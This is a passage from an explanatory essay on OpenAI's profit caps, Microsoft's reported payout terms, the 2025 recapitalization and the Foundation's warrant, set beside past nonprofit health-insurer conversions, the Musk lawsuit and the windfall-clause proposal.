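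Microsoft invested its first $1 billion four months later. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the 100-fold round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI did not publish Microsoft's cap. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now". The online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes this remark and takes it to refer to new investors. It says that OpenAI tends to negotiate caps with its investors and that "capped-profit company" is a misleading label. That criticism seems fair, since the nonprofit's claim to returns above the caps depended on a series of privately negotiated deals, and the public knew the terms of only one.

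### The lowest cap an investor will accept

Suppose an investor puts $1 into a company, expects it to succeed with probability *p*, and loses everything if it fails. If success pays *m* dollars, the investor gets *p* × *m* dollars on average, so *m* must be at least 1/*p* to break even. An investor who sees a one in ten chance of success needs at least 10 times the money back, and one who sees a one in a hundred chance needs at least 100 times. If the cap is below 1/*p*, the investment loses money on average even if the company reaches the cap every time it succeeds, and a careful investor will refuse it.

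OpenAI's first cap therefore made sense for investors who thought the laboratory had about a 1% chance of a huge success, if they ignored what their money could earn elsewhere. Money invested at 10% a year grows 2.6-fold in ten years, so an investor who expected to wait that long would need a chance of about 2.6%. Moderate success would also pay less than the cap.

OpenAI's first investors came close to their cap of 100 times their investment within about five years. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, calculated that those who invested at a $1 billion valuation had an 86-fold paper return when OpenAI planned a share sale at $86 billion. Khosla's $50 million had become $4.3 billion. Sacra divided the two valuations without accounting for dilution from new shares, so the true multiple was probably lower. By the same method, investors who bought from existing holders in 2021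 had made 4.3 times their money, and a cap would have mattered much less to them.

### Microsoft's place in the queue

The fullest account of Microsoft's terms comes from documents that journalists saw in January 2023, when Microsoft was about to invest a further $10 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's total investment would be $13 billion and that every investor had a cap. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, set out the order of payment:

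1. OpenAI's earliest investors got back what they had put in.
2. Microsoft took 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's part then fell to 49%, until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees took another 49%, until they had made about $150 billion.
4. When the caps were reached, these shares of the profits passed to the nonprofit.

The remaining 2% in step 3 went to the nonprofit, according to Fortune's report of the planned investment (2023), which cited the news site Semafor.

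The nonprofit would have waited a long time to receive all the profits. Microsoft first takes 75% until it recovers $13 billion, which requires about $17 billion of profits. It then takes 49% until it has made $92 billion, which requires another $188 billion, and during that time the nonprofit receives 2%, or less than $4 billion. Microsoft's 49% then passes to the nonprofit, which has 51% until the other investors and the staff reach their $150 billion. That happens after $306 billion of profits, counted from when Microsoft recovered its $13 billion. By then the nonprofit has received about $64 billion, roughly a fifth of the total, and it receives all profits from that point on.

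OpenAI was a long way from such profits. It was projected to lose more than $508 million in 2022, and the $323 billion it would have to earn was nearly four times what Microsoft, one of the most profitable companies in the world, had earned before tax the previous year. Kahn described the deal as OpenAI lending itself to Microsoft for a period that depended on how fast OpenAI could make money.

Microsoft would have received $105 billion, made up of its original $13 billion and a $92 billion profit. That is about eight times what it put in, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. By the break-even rule, Microsoft needed to believe that OpenAI had at least a 12% chance of reaching the cap. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that the $92 billion figure also appeared in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which became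 public during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the investment "worked out well because we took the risk".

The cap was also looser than it first appeared. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not acknowledge this, but testimony at the trial supported it. According to GeekWire, a footnote in a Microsoft memo showed the 20% increase, which could roughly double the return within four years.

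Raising the cap by 20% a year soon undoes it. Four increases take a $92 billion cap to $191 billion, and ten take it to $570 billion. If investors have not reached the cap, and it grows by 20% a year while the company grows by 15%, the amount left for the nonprofit shrinks and eventually disappears. The nonprofit would have gained only if OpenAI grew faster than 20% a year for a long time, or paid off its investors early. OpenAI may have needed to offer the increase because investors were tired of waiting for profits, but it replaced a fixed cap with something closer to a loan at 20% interest.

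### A cap compared with a plain share

A simple version of the cap shows what the nonprofit gains and loses. Let *C* be the total that all investors and employees can receive, and let *V* be the value of the company. If they are paid first, the nonprofit gets nothing until *V* exceeds *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. With an ordinary share *s* it gets *sV* whatever happens. The two are equal when

*V* − *C* = *sV*, which gives *V* = *C* / (1 − *s*).

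If other investors' total returns are capped at *C* and the nonprofit receives everything above that, the nonprofit would do equally well with a 26% share when total returns are *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35*C*. Below that value the nonprofit does better with the share, and above it the cap is better by 74 cents for every further dollar.

In an example with invented numbers, investors' caps total $250 billion, so the crossover is at $338 billion, and the company has three possible futures.

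| Outcome | Chance | Company's value | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 50% | $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| Good | 49% | $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| Extreme | 1% | $20 trillion | $19.75 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| Average | | | $222 billion | $103 billion |

The ordinary share pays more in 99 cases out of 100, but the cap is worth more than twice as much on average. Nearly all of the cap's value comes from the extreme outcome, which has a 1% chance. If the other two outcomes stay equally likely, the cap remains better on average as long as the extreme outcome has more than about a 0.2% chance.

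The cap's value therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Someone who expects AI companies to be ordinary successful businesses should prefer the 26%, but anyone who takes transformative AI seriously, as OpenAI's founders said they did, has a strong reason to prefer the cap. A charity should also care about more than the average return. A reliable $26 billion would fund a great deal of work that a charity with nothing could not do, and the second $10 trillion probably does less good than the first.

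A cap also gives investors and the nonprofit different attitudes to risk. Investors close to their limit gain little from further growth and would prefer safe profits, while the nonprofit collects everything above the limit and has a financial reason to take risks. That is an odd incentive for an organization worried about dangerous technology, although a board that took its mission seriously could ignore it. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined a better outcome, in which OpenAI's board pays investors their capped return, says goodbye to them, and goes back to running the company for humanity.

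### The terms of the recapitalization

OpenAI abandoned the cap on October 28, 2025. Investors and staff had held units that entitled them to part of the profits. That May, *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, by Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, had reported a plan to switch these units to ordinary corporate stock. The new company, OpenAI Group, gave every holder the same type of stock, whose value rises and falls in proportion to the company's, with no upper limit.

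The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI said Microsoft held roughly 27%, and would have held 32.5% without recent funding rounds, which had reduced its share by about a sixth. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the terms, and the Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

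Microsoft did well from the exchange. Under the reported terms, it could have received at most about $123 billion, and only out of many years of future profits. That total includes its original $13 billion, the $92 billion profit and one 20% increase in that profit. After the exchange, it had stock worth $135 billion that could rise further. In return, it gave up the right to 49% of OpenAI's profits while it was collecting the $92 billion.

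Microsoft also kept a claim on OpenAI's revenue that is paid before any shareholder receives a return. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft would reportedly keep receiving about 20% of that revenue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In May 2026 Reuters relayed a report in The Information that the two companies had agreed to limit these payments to $38 billion in total, but Reuters could not verify it. At 20%, Microsoft would reach that limit after OpenAI had taken in $190 billion. If the report is right, OpenAI capped Microsoft's revenue share after removing the cap on Microsoft's profit.

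The Foundation's warrant, which lets it obtain more shares at a price fixed in advance, was meant to restore some of the returns it lost in extreme outcomes. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. A tenfold rise would require growth of about 16.6% a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the company would then be worth $5 trillion.

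The Foundation receives only part of the value above the tenfold mark. OpenAI's description of the warrant fits a common arrangement in which the holder pays no cash and receives the gain in shares. Suppose, for illustration, that a warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10. If the share price reaches $20, the gain is $10 a share, or $1,000 in all, which buys 50 shares. At $40 the gain is $3,000, which buys 75 shares. The holder gets more shares as the price rises, but never more than 100.

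The public's claim on an extreme outcome depends most on that ceiling, which OpenAI has not disclosed. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, listed the lack of disclosure among the company's governance risks because other investors cannot calculate how much the warrant will dilute them. The Foundation's tax filing valued its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, which allows a rough guess. If that is the warrant's value as an option, the standard option-pricing formula implies that it covers shares equal to 10% to 23% of the company, assuming the share price varies by 40% to 60% a year and interest rates are 4.5%. If it is just the current price of the shares covered, the figure is nearer 5%.

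In the invented case above, the Foundation would need to own about 85% of the company in the extreme outcome for the new terms to match the cap on average. Under the highest of these guesses, it would own well under half. The warrant replaces part of what the Foundation stood to receive under the cap, probably less than half.

New share issues will also shrink the Foundation's stake. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026) reported that OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of roughly $850 billion. If the Foundation bought none of those shares, that round cut its stake from 26% to about 22%, worth about $190 billion.

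OpenAI published some of these terms itself, while others come only from journalists, leaked documents or testimony.

| Term | Who made it known |
|---|---|
| 100-fold cap for the first investors; later caps negotiated one by one; excess to the nonprofit | OpenAI, 2019 |
| Caps for new investors in single digits | Altman, in a 2021 remark |
| Microsoft's 75% and then 49% of profits; the $150 billion limit for other investors and staff | Press reports from documents, 2023 |
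| Microsoft's $92 billion | Press reports, 2023; Microsoft documents in court, 2026 |
| Caps rising 20% a year from 2025 | Press reports, 2023; testimony about a Microsoft memo, 2026 |
| 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and no more caps | OpenAI, 2025 |
| The warrant's 15-year, tenfold test | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Number of shares the warrant covers | Nobody so far |
| Microsoft's 20% of revenue and its $38 billion limit | Press reports, 2025 and 2026 |

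### Why OpenAI gave up the cap, and what critics think it cost

OpenAI gave two main reasons. The company needed a structure that would let it raise capital and keep talented staff, and Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The timing argument is serious because a charity that wants to prepare society for AGI needs money beforehand, and under the cap it might have received little until investors had collected hundreds of billions of dollars. Nadella said in court that "if the pie became larger, obviously the nonprofit would benefit as well", eNCA reported.

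Investors pressed for the change. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Without that money, the nonprofit might have held a large claim on a much less valuable company.

Critics answer that the nonprofit already owned something far more valuable than a 26% stake. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Fortune (2025) described a wider complaint that profits owed to a charitable purpose might go to venture investors, cofounders and employees. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) named Microsoft and OpenAI as the clear winners.

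The reported caps allow a rough test of the critics' claim. Microsoft's $92 billion and the others' $150 billion total $242 billion, or $290 billion after one 20% increase. Subtracting that from $500 billion leaves the nonprofit with $210 billion, compared with the $130 billion in stock it received.

The subtraction probably understates the value of what the nonprofit had. A valuation of $500 billion is an average over possible futures, and a right to everything above a limit is worth more when those futures differ widely. If the company had an even chance of being worth nothing or $1 trillion, the average would still be $500 billion, but the nonprofit would get $710 billion half the time, or $355 billion on average. A 26% stake would be worth $130 billion on average however widely the futures differed.

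But the $290 billion leaves out everyone who invested after early 2023. Under the old system, the company would have had to pay each new investor up to a cap before the nonprofit received the excess. If investors in the $40 billion round had been allowed five times their money, their caps would have added $200 billion to the total, leaving the nonprofit with only $10 billion. The 20% annual increases in the caps would also reduce the nonprofit's share. Mowshowitz is right that the nonprofit gave up a claim of great potential value, but the figures needed to estimate that value, especially the caps promised to later investors, are not public.

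OpenAI's argument about raising capital does not show that 26% and a warrant of undisclosed size were a fair price for the Foundation's claim on returns above the cap. An investor who bought in at $850 billion with a tenfold cap would not reach it until the company was worth about $8.5 trillion. If investors put little value on outcomes beyond that, they should have accepted a cap in return for a small discount, and OpenAI did not need to abolish it. If they put a lot of value on those outcomes, the Foundation should have received a lot for giving up its claim.

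OpenAI could reply that investors disliked the complexity of the caps more than their size. Units with a different limit for each holder are hard to value and would be awkward to list on a stock exchange, which OpenAI began preparing to do in 2026. Staff also compare their pay with the ordinary shares they could get elsewhere. These are good reasons to give everyone the same kind of stock, but OpenAI could have done that and still kept most of the cap's effect by giving the Foundation a large warrant with several price tests, so that its part of the company grew as the outcome became more extreme. Unless the undisclosed number is surprisingly large, the Foundation took a better deal in ordinary outcomes and a worse one in the extreme outcome that the cap was designed for.

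### Limits on returns outside AI

OpenAI's nonprofit never received any returns above the cap, because the company was still losing money when it removed the cap. Governments have a longer record of limiting investors' returns by law in other fields.

Britain created the community interest company in 2005 for businesses that serve a public purpose. The law limits total dividends to 35% of the profits available for distribution. If the company closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and what remains goes to another organization with a public purpose. The government originally limited the dividend on each share as well, but loosened that limit in 2010 and dropped it in 2014 because it put investors off. It kept the other two rules, so a company's directors still cannot promise the remaining assets to a new investor.

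New York State's Mitchell-Lama programme, which began in 1955, gave private developers cheap mortgages and tax relief to build homes for people on middle incomes. In exchange, the owners accepted controlled rents and a limit on their yearly return, originally 6% of what they had invested. They could leave the programme after 20 years by paying off the mortgage. The limit cost them little at first, but when New York rents rose far above the controlled level, it became expensive and the owners of tens of thousands of apartments left.

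## What a charity is owed when its company goes commercial

OpenAI's caps were terms in private contracts, so the parties could agree to drop them. The claim to everything above the caps belonged to a charity, and a charity's managers have much less freedom to give things away. If they accept too little, a state official can refuse the deal or sue. American officials slowly learned how to do this, at some cost to the public, after nonprofit health insurers and hospitals began becoming for-profit businesses in the 1980s.

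### Property tied to a purpose

A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. A nonprofit corporation owns its assets outright, but state law ties them to its purpose in much the same way. British law calls this restriction an asset lock. The restriction still applies if the charity closes. If the charity's purpose becomes impossible, a court chooses a new one as close as possible to the original, under the doctrine of cy pres.

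The lock protects the value of a charity's property. The charity can still sell what it owns, but it must receive fair value, which is roughly what a willing and well-informed buyer would pay. A charity that sells a $10 million clinic for $10 million has as much to spend on its purpose as before. If it sells the clinic to its own managers for $6 million, they gain $4 million of charitable property.

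Someone who buys a whole company usually pays more than the stock-market price of its shares, because the buyer can then appoint the directors. A charity that gives up a controlling stake for the price of ordinary shares has therefore accepted too little. Sometimes no sum is enough, because a charity founded to keep a dangerous technology safe may need control of the company more than money.

A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large part of it, and no single member of the public has lost enough to bring a case, so the state attorney general acts for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the attorney general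 is mainly responsible for supervising charities that hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Insurance commissioners usually review conversions of health insurers.

Donors can rarely sue. Courts have traditionally not let them unless they reserved a right in the gift document, since they no longer own the property and may have motives of their own. Enforcement therefore depends on a few officials, who may be short of staff or too close to the charity's managers. Nevada's insurance commissioner had once worked for Blue Cross, a national network of nonprofit health insurers. When Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, Nevada's regulators did not first determine what the Nevada plan was worth. The state ended up with $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of what the public was owed, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*.

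### Health plans that their managers bought cheaply

A health maintenance organization (HMO) provides care through chosen doctors for a flat fee. Most early HMOs were nonprofits, partly because a 1973 federal law gave grants only to nonprofits. By the mid-1980s, almost every state let HMOs operate for profit. In California, managers could convert a plan to a for-profit company and buy it if they gave charity a sum equal to the plan's net worth (its assets minus its debts).

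FHP, an HMO in Fountain Valley, converted to a for-profit company in November 1985. A management group bought it for $38.6 million, a price negotiated with the state's Department of Corporations, and the money went to a new foundation. A rival, Maxicare, had offered $50 million and sued to block the conversion. The attorney general sided with Maxicare, but a judge ruled that a converting plan did not have to sell to the highest bidder. Seven months later FHP was preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that valued the company at up to $225 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Offering Puts FHP Corp.’s Value at Six Times Its Purchase Price*.

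Part of that $225 million would have been the new investors' own cash, so it is fairer to compare what the managers paid with the value of the shares they would keep. Those shares were worth between $143 million and $171 million, about four times what the managers paid. FHP's revenue had grown by 48% in a year, but that alone cannot explain a fourfold rise in seven months. The attorney general sued to recover the difference for charity, and the conversion stood.

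A co-director of Consumers Union's west coast office listed similar cases in a 1996 article for The American Prospect. Consumers Union, a consumer group, fought many of these deals.

| HMO | Value at conversion | Market value afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 in 1984 | $45 million, less than a year later | 125-fold |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 in 1984 | $20 million in 1986 | 200-fold |
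| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million in 1985 | $40 million in 1986 | 10-fold |
| FHP | $38 million in 1985 | $135 million, two years later | 3.6-fold |

The valuation methods made such results likely, though an opponent of the conversions may well have picked the worst ones. Some regulators counted only tangible property and left out the company's name, its contracts with doctors and its list of subscribers, which can be worth more than everything else an HMO owns. Suppose an HMO has a net worth of $40 million and a yearly profit of $15 million. A buyer willing to pay ten times yearly profit would offer $150 million. If regulators value the HMO at its net worth, the charity receives $40 million, and whoever buys the HMO at that price gains $110 million.

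Health Net, a much larger Californian HMO, tried the same thing in 1991. Its managers offered $108 million, a value the accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated under state guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* reports that they would pay $15 million at once and the rest over 15 years from Health Net's own income. The charity would in effect have lent them most of the purchase price. Health Net said it needed access to capital and a way to attract talented executives, the same reasons OpenAI gave more than thirty years later.

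After Consumers Union objected, the state rejected the valuation and Health Net's competitors started bidding. Health Net turned them down, but it had to raise its own payment to $300 million in cash and 80% of the shares in the new company. By 1996 the charity's assets were worth between $800 million and $900 million. According to The American Prospect, 33 executives had bought the other 20% of the company for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million.

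Payment in shares helps protect a charity against a low valuation. If the appraisers set the value too low, a charity that took only cash permanently loses the difference, while one that holds shares gains as the price rises. A charity with shares also bears some of the losses if the business does badly.

### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California, once Health Net's parent, tried to go commercial without endowing a charity. In 1992 it proposed what it called a restructuring, in which the nonprofit would move about 90% of its assets into a new company, WellPoint, and keep 80% of the stock while outside investors held the rest. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, and so owed nothing, because the nonprofit would still exist and own most of WellPoint. The Department of Corporations approved the plan that December. OpenAI's 2019 structure was much like this one, since it also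 put a nonprofit above a company with outside investors.

A state legislator, Phil Isenberg, then got Blue Cross to promise at least $5 million a year in charitable donations for 20 years. That adds up to $100 million, but its present value at 8% interest is only about half that. In 1993 a new corporations commissioner, Gary Mendoza, reopened the matter and rejected the company's account of how it would meet its duties. Blue Cross next offered to put all the nonprofit's assets into a foundation, but the old directors would have run it and could have spent its money on election campaigns. Consumer groups, doctors and nurses fought that offer too.

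The final plan created two foundations to receive Blue Cross's stake in WellPoint. The state required Blue Cross to dedicate the whole 80% stake to charity, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). WellPoint's shares were already publicly traded, so their market price settled most of the dispute over what the stake was worth. The company paid $10 in cash on each old share and replaced it with two-thirds of a new one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). The charity's 80 million shares therefore brought $800 million in cash and about 53 million new shares. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) put the total at over $3.2 billion, or 32 times the $100 million.

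Politics had a lot to do with this result. Governing reported that WellPoint had insulted a key legislator and annoyed the governor, and that the fight took up nearly all of Mendoza's three years in office. In Georgia, by contrast, lobbyists persuaded the legislature to let Blue Cross convert without leaving anything to charity, and the public got an $80 million foundation only after three years and a lawsuit, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*.

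WellPoint prospered after paying the full price. It became the fourth-largest health insurer in the country, and its stock price tripled. The California Endowment, one of the two foundations, still has more than $3 billion after almost three decades of making grants.

### A sale that Maryland refused

WellPoint was soon buying other converted plans, and in November 2001 it agreed to pay $1.3 billion in cash and stock for CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. Tax-exempt foundations would have received the money. Only WellPoint and one other insurer, Trigon, took part in the auction held by CareFirst's bankers, according to a valuation report by the investment firm Blackstone (2003).

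Maryland's legislature had passed laws in 2002 that required the buyer to pay in cash and the applicant to prove that a conversion was in the public interest. The insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, hired outside experts, and those who valued the company advised that it was worth much more than $1.3 billion. Executives stood to receive up to $75 million in bonuses and other payments linked to the sale.

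Larsen refused the application in March 2003 in a 300-page report (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003). According to Community Catalyst's summary, he did so because the directors had failed to get a proper price, had not considered how a sale would affect the community, and had let the company abandon its nonprofit mission. The legislature then replaced some of the directors and banned any conversion for five years.

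A regulator can also block a sale when nobody disputes the price. Kansas's insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, blocked the sale of the state's Blue Cross plan because she expected premiums to rise, and the Kansas Supreme Court upheld her decision in 2003.

An auction does not guarantee a fair price either. Anthem, a for-profit insurer, first offered $100 million for Colorado's plan and raised its bid to $155 million as others showed interest. But the plan had already signed an agreement giving Anthem half the difference if the plan accepted a higher bid. WellPoint offered $266 million but withdrew when the plan would not say whether it would enforce those terms.

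Conversions of nonprofit health organizations had endowed 139 foundations with $15.3 billion by 2001, according to a survey reported by City Limits. Some proceeds never reached a charity, including the $175 million that Virginia received from its Blue Cross plan and put into the state's general fund.

### OpenAI and the two attorneys general

OpenAI was harder to value than any of these insurers. WellPoint's stock had a market price, but OpenAI's charity held a right to the profits left after investors reached their private caps, and nobody traded that right.

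In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. Like Maxicare's bid for FHP, the offer came from a rival with its own motives, but it gave regulators a figure to compare with whatever OpenAI proposed to pay.

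On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. Later that month former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Hinton, published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. It argued that ending the nonprofit's control would remove safeguards that the charity existed to provide, which implies that no price for that control could have been fair.

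OpenAI announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and Jennings credited pressure from herself and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised plan. Control was their main condition. The Foundation kept its power over the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, adds several other obligations:

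- The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own power to choose directors. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.
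- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.
- Both headquarters must stay in California, subject to the boards' legal duties and their ability to advance the mission.

The headquarters condition protects California's economy more than the charity, whose beneficiaries mostly live elsewhere. The other conditions are useful. For example, an official who hears about a sale three weeks in advance can go to court before the shares change hands, which regulators in the 1980s often could not do.

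Little financial information about the deal has been published. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and said she had wanted the nonprofit to receive fair financial treatment, but her announcement gives no value for what the nonprofit gave up or received. California agreed not to object because it considered the deal "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, a position it reached by relying on information from OpenAI. Moelis may have done careful work, but outsiders cannot check it as they could check Blackstone's report on CareFirst.

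The Foundation's 26% stake was worth more than Musk's group had offered, and the Foundation also kept control, but OpenAI's valuation had risen a great deal between February and October. The Blue Cross foundations received the nonprofit's entire stake, while OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its claim to profits above the caps for equity. Neither state has published an estimate of what that claim was worth.

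Health regulators usually let the charity give up control and concentrated on the price. Bonta and Jennings concentrated mainly on control, which suits a charity whose purpose concerns how a company behaves. But their agreement works only if the nonprofit can actually use that control. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

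### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had tried to enforce the charity's duties as a donor. He sued in federal court in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), his claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (misleading someone who was entitled to rely on you, even without meaning to) and unjust enrichment. When the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026, it had two claims to consider against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman:

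1. Breach of charitable trust: they had taken Musk's donations for a nonprofit and used them to build a commercial company.
2. Unjust enrichment: they had made themselves rich by doing so.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. To win on the first claim, he had to show that his communications with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust and that the two men had violated it.

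*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion paid into a charitable trust, rather than to himself, and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound. He also wanted Altman off the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts. That is about 3,500 times what Musk gave, and the estimate faces the usual problem of dividing credit among contributors who were all necessary.

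The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to date from after August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes both arguments. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. The reported terms of that deal still had caps. OpenAI answered that he was years too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to end the case early because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

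On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict came while Wazzan was testifying on remedies.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether anyone breached it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive because, he said, Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. That may be true of Musk's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the charity lost anything.

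Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court and dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality", The Decoder (2026) reported. There was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact with plenty of evidence. Even a successful appeal would probably reopen only the question of timing. The University of Western Australia's commentary, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, takes the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit duties. California's attorney general kept all his legal rights in the October agreement, so the state could still act if OpenAI's information proved false.

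### What the Foundation holds and spends

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held shares in OpenAI and rights to more shares, together worth about $167 billion, which is more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation held. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it made about $41 million in grants that year to more than 200 organizations, which is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

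The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only two months and had little money before that. Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. But the attorneys general's published conditions set no minimum payout for later years. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so that rule does not apply to it. The Blue Cross foundations had to grant at least $150 million in 1996 and at least 5% of their combined assets each year after that.

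Spending has since grown. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. At that rate of approval, it would need about 17 years to meet the $25 billion commitment it announced at the recapitalization. The Foundation could go faster by selling some of its ordinary shares to pay for grants. It would keep its power to appoint the company's directors, which comes from a separate class of shares, but would give up part of any later rise in the ordinary shares' value.

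## Windfall clauses

Two attorneys general had legal leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it. No nonprofit controls Google or Anthropic, so the public can get a special share of their profits only if a government takes it or the companies promise it. A windfall clause is such a promise, made before anyone knows whether the profits will come.

O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause in 2020, with funding from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and others. A company that signs agrees to donate a set part of its profits if they reach a level no company has ever earned, roughly 1% of the world's annual economic output. It signs the contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the benefit of humanity.

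OpenAI's old profit cap limited what each investor could receive. A windfall clause lets shareholders earn any amount, because the company gives away only part of each dollar of profit above a threshold. A government imposes a tax and spends most of it on its own citizens, whereas a company agrees to a windfall clause voluntarily and the money can go to any country. A pledge may be only a public statement of intent, but the body that distributes the money could sue a company that broke its windfall clause.

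### The schedule of rates

O'Keefe's group offered an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets, with a higher rate on each further slice of pre-tax profit. The dollar figures below assume world output of about $120 trillion a year.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | The same profit today | Part of this slice that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
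| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that makes a $3 trillion profit in a year, or 2.5% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total would be about $371 billion, or 12.4% of its profit.

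The thresholds rise with world output, so a company does not owe more just because the whole economy has grown. The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to let the company and the distributor get used to the payments while they are small, and a company that has paid for years would find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil producer Saudi Aramco made enough profit to owe anything. Alphabet, Google's parent, has since passed the first threshold, but it would owe well under $1 billion.

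### Why a company might sign early

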